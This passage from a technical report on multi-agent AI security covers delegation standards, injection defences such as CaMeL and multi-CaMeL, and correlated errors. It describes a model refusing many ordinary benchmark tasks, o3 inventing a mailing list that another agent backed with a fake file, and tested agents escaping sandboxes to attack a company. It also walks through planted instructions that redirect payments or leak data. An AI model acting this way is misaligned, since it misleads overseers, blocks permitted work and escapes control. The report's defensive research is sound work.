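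This extension is the most mature form of revocation here. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that access can change automatically when an employee moves to another department or leaves. But the extension is a per-agent control over which servers an employee's software can reach. It would not have stopped the hardware purchase, because the procurement agent was still allowed to use the marketplace and only the amount had changed. A former employee's agents could not get new tokens, but token exchange alone does not cancel the tokens they already have.

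The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes the agent and lists the kinds of credentials it accepts. The calling agent obtains credentials separately and sends them with its requests. The receiving agent's developer decides what an authenticated caller may do. The payment agent can therefore verify that the triage agent is calling, but its developer has to work out how much of the claims manager's authority the triage agent has been given for that call.

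### Standards work on identity and delegation

Agents can be identified fairly reliably within one company. Reid and colleagues conclude that mature standards can already link each agent to an accountable owner. They draw on *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South and colleagues, 2025), published by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. When a company cannot trace an action to its owner, Reid and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the company's own controls. For example, agents may share an account, or an agent that serves several people may not record whom each task was for. Identity is harder to establish between companies with no common authority.

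Work on chains of agents is unfinished. In June, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a remedy for the weak record of earlier actors. According to the draft, token exchange permits such a record but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating it over several exchanges. The draft defines six options, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Partial disclosure could matter in practice because a company might not want a supplier to see every agent it uses.

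Different kinds of token also have no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom, or what type of actor each party is. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would provide a common format and let servers indicate that they support it.

Verified chains are still proposals on the maturity scale. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards, and which lapse after about six months unless someone renews them. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November and the June draft on 17 December. Prasad and colleagues addressed their April version to a different IETF working group.

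*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues (2026), proposes a broader framework in which delegation transfers responsibility and accountability along with authority, and the parties make roles, boundaries and intent clear. To apply it, a company would still have to turn "intent" into something software can check.

### What is ready and what is missing

Controls for identifying agents and narrowing their permissions are mature enough for companies to use now. The standards exist, vendors have shipped software that uses token exchange, and a company can apply the intersection rule within its own systems without waiting for others. The mechanisms are well understood, although wide adoption does not show how well they limit agents in practice.

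There is no standard method for revoking the authority of a whole chain of agents during a task, so each company has to connect its tokens, records and running agents itself. By contrast, shipped products can already remove a former employee's access, and checking a current limit before a purchase is ordinary engineering.

Methods for proving that a request serves the principal's purpose are the least developed. Suppose again that an instruction planted in a claim form leads the triage agent to request a payment to a stranger's account. Even if the payment agent held a narrow, current permission for that claim and the signed record of the delegation chain were accurate, the insurer would still pay the wrong person.

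Yang and colleagues say a delegated action must stay within limits on purpose as well as authority, resource and scope. The insurer can write some of the purpose into the permission, as in the earlier rule allowing payments only to registered accounts. But no restriction on a token can establish that the damage is real or that the repair cost as much as the claim states, so the payment agent must still rely on what the triage agent wrote.

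## Whether one agent can safely act on what another agent writes

A message can be unsafe to act on even when its sender is authentic and has valid permission. Suppose a repair shop's web page contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker's account, and the insurer's triage agent copies that instruction into its summary of a claim. The payment agent then receives the attacker's instruction from a genuine internal agent, with a valid signature.

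The handoff can even give the hostile text more authority than it had on the web page. Some developers train models to follow a user's instructions over any instructions in the material the models read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a sub-agent treats the orchestrator that calls it as its user. Text that the orchestrator found on a web page can therefore reach the sub-agent as if it came from the sub-agent's user.

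### How hostile text spreads between agents

Prompt injection spreads from one agent to another when the first agent's output includes the hostile text. An agent may include the text by accident, for example when it quotes a whole document, or because the text contains an instruction to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes this kind of spread.

An attacker's instructions can reach many agents without the agents exchanging messages. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, agents at many companies use the same online tool, and an attacker adds instructions to the tool's responses. Some agents follow the instructions. Others pass them on when they summarise the responses for agents at partner organisations.

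Researchers have measured the risk of one agent acting on another's messages much less than the risk of injection against single agents. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that prompt infection is among the attacks that existing defences cover least. Few benchmarks test the messages between agents.

Riegler and Gautam (2026) found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. So people or their agents do plant injections where other agents will read them, but the count does not measure how many agents read them, followed them or passed them on. It is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one person can run many accounts. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents.

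Laboratory tests have measured how often attacks succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, an existing single-agent benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. They divided its office, banking, messaging and travel tools among two to four specialist agents and added an orchestrator. They attempted 949 attacks on each of five models. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

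Newer models resist these particular attacks better. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result does not mean it is immune, because attackers in a large public competition adapted their methods and succeeded against every frontier model tested. The rates also include attacks in which the agent that read the hostile text did the damage itself, so they do not show how often attacks spread between agents.

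### Schemas, filters and rewording

A message schema leaves less room for hostile text. If the amount in a claim record has to be a number and the date has to be a date, neither field can hold an instruction. But the description of the damage and the supporting documents are still free text, so they can contain hostile instructions as easily as before. A schema also accepts a wrong value of the right type, such as a stranger's account number in place of the customer's.

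The insurer could replace some free text with a list of codes, such as "theft" or "water damage", although some claims will fit none of them. It could also stop sending free text to agents that don't need it. For example, the payment agent needs a claim number, an amount and an account, but not the customer's description of the accident.

Filters are meant to clean the text that remains. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one design, DataFilter, in which a separate model receives the user's request and the outside text, then removes instructions from the text while keeping what the task needs. Other methods repeatedly inspect the text and mask or rewrite suspicious parts, or restate the real task after the outside text. A company can add any of these to an existing system fairly easily, but they all depend on a model's learned behaviour, so they share the weakness of the classifiers described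 earlier.

Filtering is harder between agents because their legitimate messages are full of instructions, such as an orchestrator's "Order an assessor's report for claim 318". Removing every instruction would break the system, so the filter has to identify which ones came from the principal, and the wording alone may not be enough to tell.

Rewording each message is less promising against an ordinary injected instruction than against hidden codes, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the instruction. Rewording also disrupted the agents' work in the ChatDev tests.

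### A reader without permissions

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes take over the model that reads it, and to limit what that model can do. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed one version, the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no access to sensitive tools.

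The privileged model must not read the quarantined model's answers either, because they could contain the hostile text. Software stores each answer under a name, such as `repair_price`, and the privileged model uses only the name. It can then request a payment of `repair_price` without seeing the value or anything else from the repair shop's page.

This stops the page from starting an unplanned payment, but the quarantined model can still return a false price or the wrong account for a planned one. The insurer therefore also needs to know where each value came from.

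### Labels that follow data through a handoff

Information-flow control, described earlier, can use labels that record where each piece of data came from. The table shows an invented example of how the repair shop's page moves through such a system.

| Step | What happens | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A tool downloads the page, which gives a price of $2,400 and hides an instruction to pay a different account | Repair shop's page |
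| Summarise | The quarantined model combines the page with the claim file and includes the attacker's account number | Repair shop's page; claim file |
| Hand off | The triage agent sends the summary to the payment agent, and the software sends the label with it | Unchanged |
| Extract | Software takes the account number and the amount from the summary | Both sources, on both values |
| Pay | The payment tool accepts account numbers only from the insurer's customer register | Payment blocked |

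The block works even if no one recognises the hidden instruction. If the payment agent's plan instead looks up the account number in the customer register, the number is labelled as coming from the register and passes the check.

The amount is harder to handle because the price has to come from the repair shop. A label shows where the price came from, but not whether it is fair, so the insurer could accept web prices up to an assessor's estimate and have a person approve anything higher.

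The software has to keep the label outside the message text. If the summary just began with "source: repair shop's website", the next model could drop those words when it shortened the summary. Yang and colleagues warn about this loss of origin. It can also happen when agents update shared state, so labels have to stay attached to stored data as well as to messages. Labels also help with recovery, since an insurer that discovers a hostile page can search for every summary and file derived from it.

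Reid and colleagues recommend a looser version in which agents can tell generated files from verified ones and have instructions to give the verified ones more weight. That may also reduce honest mistakes, but unlike the payment rule in the table, it relies on the model to follow the instruction.

Labels that follow data across handoffs are an interaction control under the removal test, because the payment agent's software would have no earlier sources to check if the same summary came from a web form. The difficulty described earlier also remains. Everything a model writes inherits every label from its input, so the summary in the example carries both labels even if the model took the price from one source and ignored the other.

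### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a quarantined reader with labels. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that contains the tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores the answer as a variable.
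3. The interpreter records which sources each variable depends on.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's security policies.

Because the planning model finishes the program before any untrusted data arrives, that data cannot add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which branch runs. If the plan is "pay when the report confirms the damage", a false report can trigger the payment.

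The policies in the fourth step cover some of what sandboxes miss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how an injected prompt could send out sensitive data in a plausible message if a system permits email. CaMeL can block that email based on where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

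### Why CaMeL on every agent is not enough

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

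The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request, so it included an extra step in its plan that emailed the details to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next.

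They also prove that the weakness exists in any group with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, provided that agents can return tool results and use one tool's result in a later call. If the agent with the tool has a sub-agent, some request will make it put the tool's result in its instructions to that sub-agent. If it has only a parent, some request will make it return the result to the parent, which will use it in a second instruction. The proof shows that an unsafe request exists, not that most requests are unsafe. This conclusion closely resembles McCullough's finding from the 1980s that secure parts can form an insecure whole.

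The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The first contains plain instructions, which the sub-agent's planning model reads. The second contains named values, which the planning model cannot see. The model's program fetches these values only while running. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient, and the summary would be passed as a value.

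The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also passes on a record of where each value came from, so the receiving agent can apply the company's policies. CaMeL on a single agent is a per-agent control, while these two additions are interaction controls.

### What the tests of multi-CaMeL show

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the two designs on MultiAgentDojo. They measured completed tasks separately, with no attack present.

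| Model | Attacks succeeding: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
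| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the per-agent control. CaMeL on each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. The 0.2% was roughly nine successes in more than 4,700 attempts, but every successful attack used boundary laundering. People who favour securing each agent could fairly cite this result.

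However, the benchmark probably understates the value of the interaction control, because its attack goals come from a test for single agents. An attacker who knew about boundary laundering would try to use it. The job-applicant attack shows that such an attack can work, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

Both designs prevent a lot of legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of completed tasks under multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5's completion rate was about 21 percentage points lower with it than without CaMeL. Its security did not measurably improve on this benchmark. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test, so its figures are hard to interpret. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

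The researchers also ran 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark with an orchestrator and four specialist agents. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the average completion rate by 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points in total, but Fable 5 lost more than 20. So each of the two strongest models lost about a fifth of all tasks on one of the benchmarks. The paper doesn't report how much time or computing these defenses add. Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently increases both delay and model usage.

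Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in a database can try another source, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that option. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the substitution.

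Planning without seeing outside content had another effect in a run that the paper presents as a success. The user asked the agents to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. Under multi-CaMeL the attack failed and both people received a message, but the planning model had written the feedback before any agent opened the sites. One message praised a "clean design" on a page that contained only a name, an email address and the injected text. Completion rates may therefore overstate how much useful work the agents still do under multi-CaMeL.

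The security results have limits too. The researchers switched off all security policies, so they tested only whether hostile data could change the plan, not whether it could change the amount or recipient of a planned payment. The protocol covers only groups in which each sub-agent has one parent, and would need further work to cover peers or agents that share memory. CaMeL's interpreter also does not track some indirect influences. For example, if a program sets a claim's priority to "high" whenever a web page contains a certain word, the priority can still be labeled trusted even though the page determined it.

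Multi-CaMeL rates as a prototype on the maturity scale. The researchers have released their code, but nobody outside the team appears to have measured it in a running system. Shumailov, who worked on both versions, is employed by the company AI Sequrity.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the risk

Multi-CaMeL protects planning models by showing them less, but agents that see less can be easier to misuse when the user is the attacker. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which the user openly asks for something harmful, but did not test injected text.

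The experiments used harmful tasks from three benchmarks and varied how the agents were connected. In the star arrangement, an orchestrator gave separate instructions to four specialists. In the chain, each specialist passed its output to the next. In the mesh, the agents communicated as peers. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an older model, completed the harmful task.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
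|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Operating a desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

No arrangement was safest in every test. In the browser tests, the star's specialists received only small steps, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, which look harmless on their own. The mesh agents could see the whole goal and as a group refused more often. In the coding tests, the chain ran from design to code, review and testing, so a harmful request could reach the later agents looking like an ordinary specification. The chain refused only 8.1% of these requests at the planning stage, compared with 84.4% for the single agent.

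Hagag and colleagues let agents in star and mesh groups see everything the agents had done through a shared memory, but found a consistent improvement in only one of six comparisons. The choice of model often mattered more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks, however the researchers divided the roles. The desktop figures are the least certain because they rest on only 44 tasks.

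The two studies suggest a conflict. Hiding outside data from a planning model protects it from injected instructions, but an agent with a narrow view may be less able to recognise that its user is asking for something harmful. Neither study tested both threats at once. Schroeder de Witt, who argues for multi-agent security as a separate field, co-authored both studies.

### When agents mix several principals' data

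The messages an agent sends can also be unsafe, because an agent that works for several principals may reveal one principal's information to another, even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to training, since most models learn from conversations with a single user and not from situations where they must track who may know what.

Mireshghallah and colleagues used summaries of meetings that involved several people to test whether models keep information private. Reid and colleagues report that the models leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even though their prompts contained explicit privacy instructions. The study first appeared in 2023, so the exact rate may not apply to current models. Reid and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which models became worse at withholding information as conversations grew longer, so a test with one question and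 one answer would underestimate the problem.

The simplest remedy is to give each principal and task a separate context. If the insurer's agent starts each claim with a new context, it cannot mention one customer's injuries in a letter to another. This is a per-agent control, and it fails if the separate runs share memory. It also doesn't suit tasks such as meeting summaries, where the agent must combine information from several people.

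For those tasks, the insurer can use placeholders. The agent writes "call the customer on PHONE_318" without seeing the number, and a separate program inserts it only if the recipient is allowed to have it. If the agent chooses the wrong placeholder, or an injected instruction asks for every phone number on file, the program can refuse. Terminal 3's payroll agent, described earlier, similarly works with reference numbers instead of bank details.

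CaMeL can enforce the same kind of rule because its labels can record who may see a value as well as where it came from. Reid and colleagues also suggest inspecting outgoing messages as a last check. They suggest this mainly for structured fields, because a filter cannot easily tell whose information a sentence reveals.

Placeholders work well when an agent only has to move a value from one place to another. But an agent that judges whether a medical report supports a claim must read the report, and the agent's conclusion may reveal what the report contained. For example, a letter that refuses a claim "because of an earlier back injury" discloses the injury even if it copies no protected field.

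## Whether agents that check one another reduce errors, and the case for using fewer

Agents also make mistakes and pass them on when no attacker is involved. A common safeguard is to have agents check one another. A reviewer agent corrects another agent's work, several agents debate a question, or they vote on the answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, relies on redundancy and consensus for reliability instead of improving each agent. By the removal test, a reviewer is a per-agent control because it would review the same text the same way whoever wrote it. A vote is a group control because it combines several agents' answers. Both work well only if the agents make different mistakes.

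### What a vote can correct

Suppose an insurer has three agents vote on whether a policy covers a claim, and each agent is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two agents are. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, and the two extra agents add expense without improving accuracy.

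Real agents probably fall in between. Suppose one claim in ten contains a misleading clause that fools every agent, and each agent errs independently on 11.1% of the other claims. Each agent is still wrong on 20% of all claims. The vote is wrong on all the misleading claims and 3.4% of the rest, or 13.1% of all claims.

| Agents' errors | One agent | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of very many |
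|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | Close to 0% |
| Half of them shared | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% | Close to 10% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The 60% figure comes only from the smaller dataset, although Reid and colleagues apply it to the whole study of more than 350 models.

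Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key might explain part of this, because accurate models would then agree on correct answers that were marked wrong. Shared mistakes also make models less reliable as reviewers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct.

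These results predate the current models, but later work suggests the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Weaker models in the group cannot fully explain the vote's lower accuracy. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

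Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since an outcome nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Why debate can do worse than a vote

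Debate takes more computation than voting and often gives worse answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among five agents 74.7%, and a debate among the same five 71.5%. The vote used the agents' answers from before the debate, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Comparing the debate only with the single run would have shown an improvement.

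Evidence for multi-agent systems often comes from comparing several agents with a single model that answers only once. Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat a single run. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times and take a vote among its answers.

Discussion can raise or lower accuracy because agents may correct wrong answers or abandon right ones. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers that discussion corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share *p* of the answers was right beforehand, the share that is right afterwards is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. Accuracy therefore falls whenever *p* is greater than *r*/(*r* + *h*).

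The same formula applies to a reviewer that can overrule another agent. Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones. The threshold is then about 89%. The reviewer would raise the accuracy of an agent that is right 80% of the time to 84%, but lower the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time to about 92%. A company that upgrades its main agent and keeps the old reviewer could therefore make its system worse. The formula treats *r* and *h* as fixed, although an agent may be more likely to change its answer when more of its peers disagree.

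Language models may give in too easily because developers train them to be agreeable. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found substantial conformity across a range of leading models, and Zhu and colleagues, who found that a model's confidence in its first answer was strongly related to whether it later conformed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view.

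Debate is more likely to reduce errors when agents hold different evidence. If they have all read the same documents, discussion can prompt more careful reasoning but cannot add facts. Agents with different evidence still have to share the relevant parts and interpret them correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among agents using one open-weight model, they did worse than random guessing among the four options, though stronger models might do better.

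### The contact list that never existed

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents have their own computers and share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were organising an event in San Francisco. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file and named it as if it were an export of the list. Four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

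Using models from several companies did not prevent this. Different models can correct one another if each examines the evidence independently, but these agents treated o3's claim and Sonnet's file as the evidence. AI Village says the other agents tended to take o3's inventions at face value and save them to memory. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have shown that it was not based on any evidence.

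Reid and colleagues say that the episode ended when a person stepped in, while AI Village says that the agents eventually gave up and recognised their mistake. Reid and colleagues also report that the operator later banned o3 for spreading false information, and AI Digest lists o3 as leaving on 30 November 2025. The case shows how a false belief can persist in a mixed group, but not how often this happens or whether newer models would do the same.

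### How errors build up along a chain

When agents work in sequence and no later agent repairs earlier failures, every handoff has to succeed. If each handoff is 98% reliable and failures are independent, ten handoffs all succeed about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and twenty all succeed about 67% of the time.

Later agents could repair earlier errors, but they often do not. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested groups in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works from it and a critic reviews the result. Reid and colleagues report that a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure in this study, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. In chains, the error advanced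 step by step. In the paper's model of other arrangements, an agent is more likely to adopt an error it receives from several neighbours.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) gives the best-known classification of such failures, with 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Cemri et al. developed the types from 150 traces, on which the human annotators agreed closely, and released a dataset of more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributes roughly a third of failures to miscoordination between agents. According to *Maat* (2026), the percentages changed between versions of the classification, so exact shares deserve caution.

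Two other limits matter more. Cemri et al. studied older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Their classification also does not show how many failures came from using multiple agents, because several of the failure types, such as ignoring the task specification, can also occur when an agent works alone.

Weak verification seems to persist in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to traces from three of them and found that approving faulty output separated failed runs from successful ones more than any other type of error. With Gemini 3 Flash, this error occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%.

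### Controls for honest errors

Typed handoffs, which use the message schemas described earlier, prevent some errors of omission. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on as free text, the booking agent may assume that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and book a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request is a form with empty fields for the airport and cabin class, the booking agent can stop and ask. As with any schema, a form with the wrong airport would still pass.

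Barrak's experiments suggest that structured handoffs help weak models most. The table shows the share of exam-style questions each model answered correctly, alone and when it filled all three roles.

| Model | Alone | Simple pipeline | Pipeline with structured handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% |

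GPT-4o gained almost 20 percentage points from the pipeline structure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about two. Barrak did not compare the pipelines with one model answering three times, so some of the pipelines' advantage may come from the extra attempts.

A check of the final output against the original request can catch errors missed at every handoff. In the chain of ten handoffs, a final check that caught half of all failures would leave about 9% of tasks wrong, almost the same share as ten checks that each caught half of the failures at one handoff. The final check is simpler to run, but it catches errors only after the agents have done the work, which is too late to stop a payment made midway. *Maat* describes a system that uses fixed rules to check for missing fields at handoffs and to compare outputs with requirements taken from the original request. Such rules do not share a model's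 blind spots, but they cannot determine whether a repair estimate is reasonable.

Mixing different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed models in 13 web-research configurations. Mixed groups with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups of peers did 2 points better, largely because of the stronger model in each mix. A company considering a mixed group should measure how often the candidate models make the same mistakes on its own tasks.

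Blind voting, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers, prevents conformity. Choi and colleagues' results support this method, since the first-round vote beat the debate. Blind voting does not correct mistakes that agents share from the start. It also requires answers that software can count, so it does not work for long reports.

Outside checks are the best way to address mistakes that agents share, because they do not depend on another model's opinion. The insurer can look up a policy number in its register, test a piece of code or send an assessor to inspect the damage. Using several agents is more useful when such a check exists. *WybeCoder* (2026) splits the writing of provably correct programs among agents. On one benchmark, giving extra model calls to a single copy of this system worked better than starting a second independent copy, until the total reached about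 1,200 calls. For a step-by-step approach, the threshold was about 22 calls. Many decisions cannot be checked this way, and for those the insurer may have to rely on a person.

### The case for fewer connections

These controls are meant to catch errors after a company has connected its agents. The alternative is to connect fewer agents. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs, while four form six. Removing a link stops mistakes, planted instructions and excessive authority from passing through it, and nobody has to detect them first.

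A company can reduce connections in three ways. It can use a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software sets the order of the steps and calls a model only where needed. The insurer's software could use a model to extract the amount from a claim, look up the policy, and send anything unusual to a person. Reid and colleagues recommend considering such a workflow before building autonomous agents. If the company needs agents, it can keep one active at a time and give each the full original context, as many customer-facing systems already do. It can also give each agent a narrow job, so that fewer tasks require a handoff.

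Using fewer agents often does not reduce performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate for five of their six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent's success | Change with several agents |
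|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all six benchmarks was −0.3%. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts, such as news, company filings and operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last, so dividing them created work with no benefit. Systems whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but they completed about as many tasks as the single agent and used roughly three to five times as many tokens per success.

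Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though one arrangement still gained 6% on the office tasks. The study's 17.2-fold "error amplification" for agents that work separately estimates the extra work from coordination failures rather than the increase in failed tasks. Those agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

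The models in that study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, but single agents may have an even greater advantage with stronger models, because these pass the 45% mark on more tasks. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol planned eight electricity systems both as a single agent and as a group. The costs were identical for five systems and slightly higher with the group for the other three. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better on questions that require several linked facts when both designs use the same number of thinking tokens. The small gains that Lyu and colleagues found from parallel coding sub-agents fit this pattern.

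### What a company gives up

The loss from using one agent instead of several was largest in financial analysis, where a company would have given up more than a third of the successes that several agents achieved. Parallel agents can also finish sooner, which may matter more to the company than the extra cost.

A single agent also has to keep the whole task in one context, and models use information less reliably as the context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this loss with the loss at handoffs to choose between a single agent and a divided system. The study measured both losses separately on a ledger task, then used them to predict which design would perform better. It also predicted the divided system's success rate to within 9 percentage points. A company could run a similar test before it commits to either design.

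Using fewer agents can also weaken security. One agent that handled a claim from start to finish would have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, while several narrow agents could divide them. A fixed workflow can also keep permissions separate, with a model call that only reads the claim form and ordinary software that makes the payment, but the insurer has to be able to list the steps in advance. For an open-ended investigation into suspected fraud, the insurer would have to choose between one agent with broad access and several agents whose messages it must control.

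## Whether a group of agents can be watched and stopped

A company that runs several agents together needs to notice when they start doing something it did not intend, and be able to stop all of them. OpenAI did neither in time in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when agents it was testing escaped their sandboxes and attacked another company. In its technical report that August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

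### How 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI meant them to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised in the shared download service. About 700 of them then joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

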